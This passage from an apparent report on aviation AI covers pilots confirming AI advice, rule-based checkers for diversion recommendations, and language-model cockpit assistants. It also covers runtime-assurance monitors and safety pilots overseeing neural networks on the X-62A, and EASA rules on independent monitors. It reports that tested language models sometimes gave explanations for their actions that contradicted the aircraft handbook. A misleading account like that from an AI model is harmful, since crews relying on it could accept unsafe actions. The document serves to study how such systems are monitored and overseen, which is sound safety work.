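AI mistakes are also far more common in experiments than they would be in an approved system. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff considered 12 emergencies: three without AI support, three with a display of information from the AI, and six with both information and a recommendation. The researchers set the simulated AI's accuracy at 75 per cent and warned participants that it could make mistakes. Someone who has been warned and sees a mistake within minutes has good reason to stay alert.

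A pilot would have much less reason. The European recordings contain about one first advisory for every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. If one in 1,000 advisories were bad, the pilot could expect a bad one about every 9,000 years. Pilots could not learn from experience what such an error looks like, so airlines would have to teach it in a simulator.

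Trust can also fall too far. Hobbs and Li explain that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly once it makes a mistake. In one study of automatic ground collision avoidance, a pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single mistake. Overtrust lowers h in the formula and undertrust raises f, so either can make confirmation less useful.

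### What the pilots' associations want

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, as saying that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority". The ECA also warned against rules that could give an AI even limited authority where safety is at stake. Its *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, because an independent decision-maker can adapt to situations that nobody predicted.

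In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, set out requirements for pilot confirmation in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They say an AI should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose an option, if any, and start the action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

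ECA and IFALPA argue that if pilots remain accountable for the result, they need matching control and understanding. They also warn that an AI may stop responding outside its operational design domain, or invent a solution without alerting the pilot. Flight 72, on which the captain's stick briefly had no effect, supports the demand for an override.

But these conditions take time to meet. Comparing several options and reading the AI's confidence in each takes longer than following one instruction, and pilots already struggle to follow one instruction in 8 seconds. If a pilot has to press a button within 5 seconds and cannot check the advice, approval is a formality that adds delay and makes the pilot appear responsible for a decision the AI effectively made.

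The associations would not necessarily defend that kind of approval either. They regard "black box" systems as unsuitable for use on board aircraft and want AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system. This implies keeping a neural network out of collision avoidance unless its developers can make it traceable, whether or not a pilot confirms its output. In their notice, IFALPA and IFATCA ask pilots to respond correctly and promptly to TCAS advisories, which is consistent with this position because TCAS is a conventional, already certified system. The disagreement is mainly about whether a certified monitor could make an untraceable network acceptable, and nothing in the associations' paper suggests they think it could.

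EASA also warned in its September 2026 paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and called for a workable role with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Given the European radar data, it is hard to call the role realistic if a pilot with 25 seconds left must judge a climb advisory before acting on it. A crew choosing a diversion airport has enough time, so whether their role is realistic depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad.

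## Checking AI advice on flight decisions

When a crew asks an AI where to divert, a conventional program can check the answer before the crew judges it. A monitor supervising an AI that flies the aircraft can block a command or start a recovery. Advice does not move the aircraft, so a program checking it can only remove an option from the list or attach a warning.

Suppose a twin-engine airliner loses an engine in cruise, and an AI ranks three diversion airports for the crew. The aircraft has 4,000 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute and must land with at least 1,200 kg left. In its present condition it needs 1,900 metres of runway, including a safety margin. To keep the example simple, the crew may land anywhere with a cloud base of at least 300 feet.

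| Airport | AI's ranking | Flying time | Runway | Forecast cloud base | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25 min | 1,700 m | 1,500 ft | Rejected: runway too short |
| B | 2 | 55 min | 3,000 m | 800 ft | Passed |
| C | 3 | 35 min | 2,400 m | 600 ft | Passed |
| D | Not listed | 30 min | 3,500 m | 2,000 ft | Not checked |

### Ruling out impossible airports

If F is the fuel on board, R the reserve and b the fuel burned per minute, an airport is within range when the flying time t satisfies

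t ≤ (F − R)/b = (4,000 − 1,200)/40 = 70 minutes.

The runway and weather rules are simple comparisons. Engineers can write all three rules as requirements and certify the program that applies them. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for planning tasks outside aviation. A program checks a language model's plan against written rules and reports any broken rules to the user and the model. The model then produces a new plan. In the example, the AI could suggest another airport to replace airport A.

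The checker has to get its numbers from a source other than the AI. If the AI misread A's runway as 2,700 metres long and the checker used that figure, A would pass. The numbers also need exact definitions. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots chose diversion airports in a simulator with the help of a planning tool, and 17 of them wondered exactly what the tool took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve or whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. If the 1,900-metre requirement assumed an undamaged aircraft and the aircraft actually needed 2,500 metres, the checker would wrongly pass C.

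Loose limits catch only gross errors. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), a method for grading language models' flight predictions, accepts any vertical speed between −10,000 and 10,000 feet per minute as plausible. A descent at 9,000 feet per minute just above the ground would pass this check, so the method needs separate checks for physics and safety.

### Poor rankings and missing options

With A removed, B moves to the top of the list. C is 20 minutes closer, which matters on one engine, but B has a longer runway and a higher cloud base. None of the three rules determines how many minutes an extra 600 metres of runway is worth. Engineers could assign weights to the criteria and have the checker calculate a score, as Zhang's planning tool did. But the checker would then show only whether the AI's advice was consistent with the engineers' weights.

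A regulation can settle some rankings. American airline crews must land a twin-engine aircraft at the nearest suitable airport after an engine failure, which seems to put C ahead of B. But much of the judgement then goes into deciding which airports are suitable. In one of Zhang's scenarios, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva. Mountains and a fairly strong crosswind counted against returning, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle.

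The AI's worst mistake in the example is leaving out D, and a checker that examines only the AI's list cannot detect it. Designers could have the checker apply its rules to every airport in a database. It would then find D and could show that D is closer than B or C and has a longer runway and a higher cloud base. This would give the crew good reason to ask why D was missing, but it wouldn't prove that D is better. D might have no fire crew on duty, or its only stand for a large aircraft might be occupied.

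An AI can also list an airport but leave out a fact about it. Searching a larger database doesn't help if the fact isn't in it.

### Pilots and the airport that was filling up

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of omission. In their last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The planning tool favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the tool did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information shown in its table.

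The study compared four versions of the tool, with eight pilots using each. The tool used a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, but its recommendations were still hard to trace to any one factor.

| What the tool showed | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | Pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A plain table of airports | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
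| Coloured warnings, in normal flight and in the emergency | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations, in the emergency only | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Coloured warnings in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between one pilot and six is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is 0.92 to 39. Two of the pilots who received recommendations only in the emergency still thought of the traffic. Both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

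The results for coloured warnings are relevant to rule-based checkers, which would produce similar warnings. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Many pilots considered the wet runways harmless but still found the red hard to ignore. Four of the eight pilots who saw warnings but no recommendations chose Hanover. The increase in pilots choosing Hanover was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a checker with a rule for a minor problem could steer a crew away from it and towards a serious problem that no rule covers.

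Pilots who had used the tool in normal flight before it gave any recommendations thought of the traffic as often as pilots with the plain table. In another scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack, they decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who saw only recommendations, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Many had already picked an airport in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. The pilots who saw only recommendations tended to start from the tool's suggestion and then had to check it.

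AI advice did not always change the pilots' decision. For the heart attack, all 24 pilots with AI support chose Casablanca, as did seven of the eight without it.

### Cockpit assistants in development

Many airlines teach a decision method called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The hyphen represents a pause for reflection before the decision. Kairós Aeroespacial has built a cockpit assistant, FOR-DEC AI, around the method. AVweb reports that it is designed to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty.

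The assistant was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's AI Days in Cologne in September 2026. Its selection is not an approval, because EASA accepted concepts as well as products and took entries by questionnaire. Kairos Aeroespacial's brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, claims validation in an A350 simulator but gives no results.

Following the six steps could make advice easier to check, because the crew can compare the assistant's facts and options with their own before they see a decision. But if the assistant supplies the options and leaves out a good airport, the crew will not find it by comparing the listed ones, however carefully they do so.

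The German Aerospace Center tested another assistant, AIR-DA, with 21 commercial pilots in the autumn of 2025. Collins Aerospace developed it with Boeing as part of JARVIS, an EU-funded project. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, each pilot flew three simulated phases of flight with and without the assistant, which supported decisions during cruise. The team was still analysing the results when CORDIS published the article.

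The test was partly meant to find out how much AIR-DA could help a pilot flying an airliner alone for part or all of a flight. Flying alone would remove one of the best checks on the advice, a second pilot. A pilot in Zhang's study said that a captain should let the first officer suggest an airport before revealing a preference, so that each can find the other's mistakes.

### Language models as advisers

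A language model can combine manuals, weather reports and aircraft data in a single answer, so it could help advise pilots on flight decisions. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to a flight simulator. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the system finds the ten most relevant passages in the aircraft's documents and sends them to the model with the flight data and details of nearby airports.

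Three professional pilots tried it with a suspected fuel leak and a double hydraulic pump failure during an approach. All three valued its suggestions of where to divert, but they wanted it to have more information about runway directions and official notices of temporary problems, such as closed runways. Without those notices, the model could recommend an airport whose only long runway was closed. A rule-based checker with access to the notices would catch that error. Three pilots are far too few to show how often the advice is wrong.

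Later studies tested more models but did not test their advice on diversions. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) used 300 multiple-choice questions on regulations, airport ground operations and general aviation knowledge. The best model answered 82.7 per cent correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for the best model in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95 per cent in a small, informal quiz.

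A model that can give the right answer may still fail to carry out a procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The models read instruments and set switches while a human pilot was assumed to be flying. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and broke no safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs but completed only 53.4 per cent of the tasks on all three attempts. The models had no handbook or checklist, so a model given either might do better.

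In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical results but left other goals unmet. Only 20 runs met every goal but broke a safety rule. For most models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another attempt at the same task, so a crew would find it hard to learn which steps a model tends to omit.

The models' explanations could also mislead a crew. Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by four of the models and found that in 39 per cent, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. In one run, a model restoring electrical power after a fire left the standby battery off, explaining that switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. A pilot who did not consult the handbook might accept this explanation because it sounds sensible.

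The scoring program caught these omissions because the handbook sets out what each procedure must achieve. A conventional checker could do the same in the cockpit if it had reliable data on the switches and systems. It would work much better for emergency checklists than for diversions, which have no equivalent list of everything a good decision must take into account.

### An approved system that picks the airport

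Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport without waiting for a pilot to agree. It bases the choice on runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). It can start automatically or when a passenger presses a button. The FAA first certified the system in May 2020, and it is now available on more than 15 aircraft models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

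Autoland also has to rank airports, but its purpose makes the ranking easier to specify. If the pilot is unconscious, landing at any airport where it is safe to do so is far better than continuing, so the system does not have to find the one with the best maintenance or the most convenient onward flights. Its designers can fix the selection rules in advance and test them with conventional methods, and an occasional second-best choice is acceptable.

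Autoland's only recorded use in a real emergency, the King Air landing near Denver in December 2025, differed somewhat from the situation it was designed for. Daleo, in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, reports that Autoland activated by itself when cabin pressure fell too low. The two pilots were conscious but decided to let it continue because the flying conditions were complicated. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

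The pilots remained in charge in the sense that they could have overruled Autoland. But the system had chosen the airport and was already flying there, and the pilots didn't have to do anything for it to continue.

A similar program could also check an AI's advice by choosing an airport independently and alerting the crew when the two choices differ. It would catch some poor rankings and omissions. It would also alert them when there was a good reason for the AI's choice, such as a better hospital, so the crew would still have to decide which choice was right.

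### Whether the pilot really decides

Kairós says of its assistant that "The pilot remains the decision-maker", and Schlichting and colleagues call pilots and other experts the "final authority". Both statements are about who has the authority to choose, and neither is evidence that the pilot will notice bad advice. In the Hamburg scenario, every pilot was free to reject the recommendation and none was under time pressure, yet six of the eight who saw recommendations only in the emergency chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

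The claim is most convincing when the AI recommends an infeasible airport. A crew with charts, fuel gauges and a weather report can see that a runway is too short or the cloud base too low without relying on the AI. They can also judge a ranking if they know which factors it includes and have their own view of what matters most. To notice what the AI left out, they need to list some options before they see the AI's, or ask someone with other information. Some pilots in Zhang's study said they would ask air traffic control how busy Hanover was, and the researchers then told them the airport was running out of capacity.

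These checks take time, and waiting can remove options. In the engine-failure example, airport B is 55 minutes away and the aircraft can fly for 70. If the crew circle while they compare airports, B is out of range after 15 minutes. One pilot in Zhang's study said a full FOR-DEC analysis could take hours when there was fuel for only half an hour. In the heart-attack scenario, many pilots examined only the first airport on the list. If a crew does that with an AI's list and finds nothing wrong with the first airport, the AI's ranking in effect determines the choice of airport.

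The advice also has more influence when the crew sees the situation only through the same tool. A map and table that omit traffic will not prompt the crew to consider it, however long they study them. Designers could show every airport that passes the checks, without ranking them, and state what the checks leave out. But six of Zhang's 32 pilots found the amount of information overwhelming, and 14 said recommendations or rankings helped them focus on good options quickly.

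## Neural networks flying the X-62A under a monitor and safety pilots

The US Air Force has let neural networks fly the X-62A, with a monitor and a safety pilot ready to intervene. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 whose software can imitate the handling of other aircraft. If experimental software misbehaves, "safety trips" switch it off and give control to a pilot.

### Who can override whom

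Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, set out how several layers of protection would fit together. They analysed a hypothetical test, Have Leash, in which a neural network on the X-62A or a Learjet would join formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. In each cycle, control passes through four parts:

1. The neural network issues a command for pitch, roll, yaw and speed.
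2. The runtime-assurance filter passes on a safe command unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that avoids the lead aircraft and stays inside the test area.
3. The envelope protection monitor, which on the X-62A is the system of safety trips, compares quantities such as speed, angle of attack and g-load with fixed limits.
4. The control selector sends the aircraft either the filtered command or the safety pilot's. It chooses the pilot's if the aircraft breaks a limit or the pilot asks for control.

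| Part or person | Authority | Who or what can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Proposes commands | The filter, the envelope protection monitor and the safety pilot |
| Runtime-assurance filter | Changes the network's commands | The envelope protection monitor and the safety pilot; the crew can also switch it off or change its settings |
| Envelope protection monitor | Gives control to the safety pilot | Nothing, but it can only hand control to a person |
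| Test engineer | Selects each test, starts and stops the network, changes settings | The safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Takes control at any time | Nobody on board, though the ground station or the lead pilot can call off the test |

The crew must be able to change the filter's settings because the permitted area may change during a flight. But the filter enforces whatever boundary they enter, even a wrong one, so Hobbs and colleagues require the interface to check the values first.

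The pilot is the last means of recovery in this design, but the pilot's request for control goes through the envelope protection monitor. If that monitor failed without warning, the aircraft could lose its automatic trips and the pilot's means of taking over at once. The analysis therefore requires the monitor to default to pilot control when it has a fault.

### How the hazard analysis works

Many safety analyses start with a part that breaks. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands that people and machines give each other, and asks when each command would be dangerous. It has four main steps:

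1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a damaged aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask what would happen if it came when it should not, failed to come when needed, came too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous case, and write a requirement to prevent it.

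Sensor noise near a limit can trigger the monitor's order to give the pilot control, ending a good test unnecessarily. The network and the filter were therefore required to stay within the monitor's limits even with noisy data. If the order comes too late, the pilot may receive an aircraft that is already out of control.

The method produces requirements but no failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues left designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and unneeded interventions, and described their detailed requirements as work in progress.

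### Hazards that need no broken part

The filter could cause an accident even when it works as designed. It prevents collisions but has no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft. A turn that avoids the lead aircraft could take the X-62A into that air, where it might lose control. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to handle this danger.

Two protective layers can also conflict. Suppose the filter commands a 5 g turn to avoid a collision, but the safety trips allow only 4 g. The trips would switch off the network and the filter together, and the pilot would have to finish avoiding the other aircraft with perhaps a few seconds left. The filter must therefore be able to protect the aircraft without exceeding the trip limits.

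The time the safety pilot has to intervene depends partly on how fast the X-62A approaches the lead aircraft. Between 100 and 300 feet away, it should approach at less than 10 feet per second, but no computer enforces this limit. At 100 feet, that speed leaves more than 10 seconds before a collision, while 50 feet per second would leave only two. The designers can train the network to follow the limit, but the safety pilot has to notice if it doesn't.

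The filter's guarantee applies only if the aircraft is inside the recoverable set when the filter is turned on. If the X-62A drifts too close to the lead aircraft while the filter is off, there may be no safe command left when the crew turn it back on. The analysis requires the interface to warn the crew before they restart the filter in such a state.

Two correctly built parts can also use different units. If the filter sends a speed of 500 feet per second and the control selector reads it as 500 knots, the commanded speed will be about 70 per cent too high.

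The crew may also be confused about which layer is in control. The pilot may interfere with a test that is going well if the display wrongly shows that the pilot has control, or may not realise that the aircraft needs flying if it wrongly shows that the computers do. The fault that causes this confusion can be as minor as a wrong or missing status message on an aircraft with no other faults.

The network might stay within every limit and still manoeuvre hard enough to impair the safety pilot, who is its backup and would then be unable to take over. Hobbs and colleagues require the pilot to assess their own health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect impairment. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot end the test, so the limits on g-load matter more here.

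The layers are not fully independent, either. The network, the filter and the envelope protection monitor all receive the same position reports, so a wrong report from the lead aircraft could cause errors in all three. Hobbs and colleagues also require them to use a common time reference, which prevents late commands but adds another possible common-cause failure. The safety pilot doesn't depend on these reports alone, because the lead aircraft is visible through the window, and the test rules are meant to keep it in view. The X-62A should stay level with or below the lead aircraft when close, and the pilot should take over if the lead aircraft is out of sight for too long.

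### The Air Combat Evolution flights

Neural networks first flew the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme. In early December 2022, the software controlled the aircraft on several flights over a few days. It had started with simulated dogfights less than three years earlier, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed aircraft. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose dogfights with an F-16. Defence Connect reports that a safety pilot stayed on board to take control in an emergency.

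Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety trips made this pace possible. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an AI agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. This is an example of one benefit ASTM's committee hoped runtime assurance would bring, the freedom to change the AI without repeating the whole approval.

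Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the dogfights proved that aircraft can use non-deterministic AI safely. The flights show that a neural network can fly a fighter in close combat without an accident when trips and a trained pilot protect it. They are much weaker evidence about the network alone. The totals for flights and software changes don't show how often, if ever, a safety pilot or a trip had to take control. Even zero interventions in the 21 flights would rule out only intervention rates above about one flight in seven or eight, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also assumes the software stayed the same throughout.

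In May 2024 the X-62A flew under AI control with the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, aboard. It flew at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet, according to *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024). The flight showed how confident the Air Force was in the arrangement, but one more flight adds little to the safety evidence.

### A filter in flight

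A runtime-assurance filter flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant height:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

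Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β determines how close to a limit the filter starts to act. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. When λ is 0.5, the filter combines a pilot command of 0.5 g and a backup command of 1.5 g into a command of 1 g. At the limit, λ is 1 and the filter uses only the backup's command.

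The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and turned it away from the edge of the permitted area. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the measured g-load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the safety proof assumes. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A neural network that persistently commanded a descent might cause the same motion.

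In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The filter's limits on height, position and g-load would not prevent this, so Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. This illustrates the first premise of runtime assurance, that engineers can write down the unsafe condition.

Only a human pilot flew under Guardrails in these tests, although Singletary and colleagues say it can also supervise an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related filter with a neural network in a simulation where the X-62A had to turn away from another aircraft. The evidence for the filter therefore comes mostly from different flights than the evidence for the networks.

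### Live sensors in 2026

The networks had also flown the X-62A in simplified conditions, without real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The HAVE HEAT test programme removed the first of these limits in April 2026. An infrared sensor tracked a T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the live data to steer the X-62A into position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 completed intercepts in eight flights. The X-62A's test flights still carry a safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

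The 27 intercepts show that the agent could work with noisy data from a real sensor. They measure success at the task, not how often the agent gave an unsafe command. Live sensors also make monitoring harder. In a test, the target can transmit its own position for the monitor to compare with the infrared track, but an enemy aircraft would not.

A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the aircraft. It also tested improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern data links to the aircraft.

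### What carries over to civil aircraft

The X-62A's use of one set of limits inside another carries over well to airliners. Its experimental software may use only part of what the airframe can do, so a pilot who takes over at the edge of the software's limits still has room to recover. Airliner designers could restrict a neural network in the same way, for example to gentle turns at a safe height. Most of the interaction hazards carry over too, since an airline crew could just as easily restart a filter too late or misread which computer was flying.

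The safety pilot's role is harder to reproduce in airline flying. The Have Leash plan allows flights only in daylight and clear weather, above a minimum altitude that rules out hitting terrain. The crew rehearse every scenario in simulation and learn the limits of each protective layer beforehand. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over until it has gone. An airline pilot might have to supervise a network for hours, at night or in cloud, without the outside view that lets the safety pilot check the network independently.

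| | X-62A tests | Airline flight |
|---|---|---|
| People on board | A test crew with ejection seats | Passengers who cannot leave |
| Airspace | A military test area with little nearby traffic | Routes and airports shared with other aircraft |
| If conditions become unsuitable | The crew end the test | The flight must continue to a safe landing |
| Changes to the AI | A new version can fly within hours | A new version needs approval |

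The X-62A has ejection seats, which changes what the backup has to achieve. If the network, the monitor and the pilot all fail, the crew may still survive, whereas the same failure on an airliner would probably kill everyone on board. Hobbs and Li explain that military safety rules rate each risk by its likelihood and severity instead of applying the civil one-in-a-billion limit.

None of these flights went through civil certification, and they are far too few to replace it. If the 21 ACE flights and the eight HAVE HEAT flights had lasted two hours each, they would total 58 hours, but supporting even the limit for a major failure takes 300,000 failure-free hours.

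## What European and American regulators accept

Europe has no binding certification rule yet for neural networks in aircraft, and the FAA's main document on the subject is a plan for future work. A company seeking approval, called the applicant, therefore has to agree on many of the requirements with the authorities for each project.

European and American documents on AI carry very different weight, ranging from enacted law to proposals and drafts. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk AI. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, proposed formal rules in NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, and published a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024.

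| Document | Status | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Law | Mostly indirect, through future aviation rules |
| Special condition | Binding on one project | Sets what that aircraft or system must meet |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Shows what EASA is likely to ask for at Levels 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None until EASA adopts it |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft for comment | Shows EASA's thinking on Level 3 |
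| FAA roadmap | Plan | Gives principles but no requirements |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary standard | Counts only if the authority accepts it |

An authority writes a special condition when its general rules do not cover a new technology. EASA reported in 2023 that it was already using special conditions to apply its first concept papers to certification projects. EASA may also apply the objectives in Issue 02 to a project, but the paper states that following it does not guarantee approval. At present, an applicant can therefore seek approval for a particular Level 1 or Level 2 system if no AI component contains a part that needs Level A or B. The risk must be no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system.

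### What EASA wants monitored

Four objectives in Issue 02 deal with monitoring. The examples in the table apply them to a network that finds the runway in camera images.

| Objective | What the system must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how confident it is in the AI's output | The position is accurate to within 5 metres |
| EXP-05 | Check that the inputs are within the ODD | The image is as bright as the images the network was trained for |
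| EXP-06 | Check that the outputs are within set performance limits | The estimated position does not jump 50 metres between images |
| EXP-07 | Check that the confidence is high enough | The system flags any estimate with a margin wider than 10 metres |

EXP-05 covers the range of the inputs and their distribution, which need different checks. Suppose the ODD allows distances of up to 5 kilometres from the runway, and 90 per cent of the training images were taken within 2 kilometres. An image from 6 kilometres is out of range, and a program can reject it at once. If an airline's crews mostly use the system between 4 and 5 kilometres, every image is within range but the distribution doesn't match that of the training images. A program can detect this only after seeing many images, so the check is much more useful for reviewing the system's performance over weeks than for stopping a bad landing.

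These objectives require the system to detect a problem, and a further one requires it to record the result. None of the four requires a handover to a backup. EASA covers the response in its safety assessment guidance, which distinguishes the AI component's ODD from the whole system's operational domain. For example, a landing system might be meant for use by day and night although its network was trained only on daylight images. At night, the system has to continue by other means, such as a radio landing aid. Outside the whole system's operational domain, it cannot do its job, and EASA expects an alert and a procedure that keeps the flight safe.

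EASA acknowledges that checking the boundaries is fairly simple when the input is a few numbers and can be much harder when it is an image. For images, it suggests using a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector is usually a learned component itself, so EASA's limit on assurance levels would apply to it too. It could help meet EXP-05 but could not serve as the Level A monitor needed where a failure would be catastrophic.

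### Why the monitor belongs outside the AI constituent

EASA applies its limits to what it calls an AI constituent. This is a part of the system that contains at least one trained model and may also contain conventional software, such as a program that prepares the images. Two restrictions apply for now:

1. An AI constituent may not contain any item that needs Level A or B.
2. Developers may not lower the level of one item in the constituent because another item protects against its errors.

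EASA says it imposed the restrictions because experience in service is limited and some of the hardest objectives lack accepted methods. It intends to revisit the restrictions as experience grows.

Because of these two restrictions, it matters where the developer draws the boundary of the constituent. The first restriction excludes a Level A monitor from the constituent. A Level C monitor can be inside, but under the second restriction it cannot lower the level of the network it checks.

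The rules differ for a monitor outside the constituent. EASA tells applicants to assign assurance levels down to the constituent as a whole, and says they may adapt ARP4754 to do so. ARP4754 allows developers to divide the requirement between two independent parts. The table applies ARP4754's rules to an AI constituent.

| Worst effect of a wrong output | AI constituent alone | With an independent monitor outside it |
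|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Needs Level A, so EASA will not accept it | Possible with the monitor at A and the constituent at C |
| Hazardous | Needs Level B, so EASA will not accept it | Possible with the monitor at B and the constituent at D, or with both at C |
| Major | Needs Level C, which EASA may accept | A monitor is not needed to stay within EASA's limit |

On this reading, an external monitor could make a neural network eligible for functions that EASA would otherwise rule out. EASA does not state that conclusion in Issue 02, and an applicant would need EASA's agreement for its particular project. The developer would also have to show that the monitor is independent of the AI and that the network qualifies for Level C.

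For a catastrophic failure, ARP4754 allows developers to build both parts to Level B, but that option is also unavailable because the AI constituent would then contain a Level B item. The monitor therefore has to meet the full Level A requirement.

### What a backup can make up for

A separate chapter of Issue 02 covers safety risk mitigation. EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a network well enough, or to complete all the work on its training and testing. The applicant must then decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. This is more likely if the AI has high authority or a critical function, and the applicant also considers experience in service.

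As a first protection, EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output in real time, making the AI-based system passive if necessary, and recovering with "a traditional backup system". This is runtime assurance, though the chapter does not use the term. EASA adds that the protection may have to be independent of the AI. It also suggests letting the crew switch the AI off, where suitable, so that its errors do not distract them.

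The backup can make up only for partial coverage of the objectives on learning assurance and explainability. For example, if a developer cannot explain why the runway network relies on certain parts of an image, a monitor using satellite navigation could reduce the remaining risk. The monitor could not make up for a missing safety assessment, or for training data that an attacker could alter because the developer had ignored information security.

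EASA's 2026 conference paper applies a stronger version of the same idea to AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if the organisation relies on the output without such a check. An engineer can recalculate every result before anything reaches an aircraft, whereas a monitor in flight has a fraction of a second and usually checks only that a command is safe, not that it is correct.

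### Failure rates for a neural network

Safety assessors do not normally put a number on software's reliability, but Issue 02 asks developers to estimate how often an AI constituent will fail when the safety assessment needs a figure. EASA describes one possible method, which starts from the error rate on known data and adds an allowance for new data:

expected error = measured error + generalisation gap.

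Suppose the runway network is badly wrong in 0.05 per cent of the images used to measure its performance, and the developers can show that the rate on new images is at most 0.03 percentage points higher. They would then assume an error rate of 0.08 per cent, or one image in 1,250. If conventional software in the constituent removes nine out of ten of those errors, the rate falls to one in 12,500. A check inside the constituent can reduce the calculated failure rate, but it cannot lower the network's assurance level.

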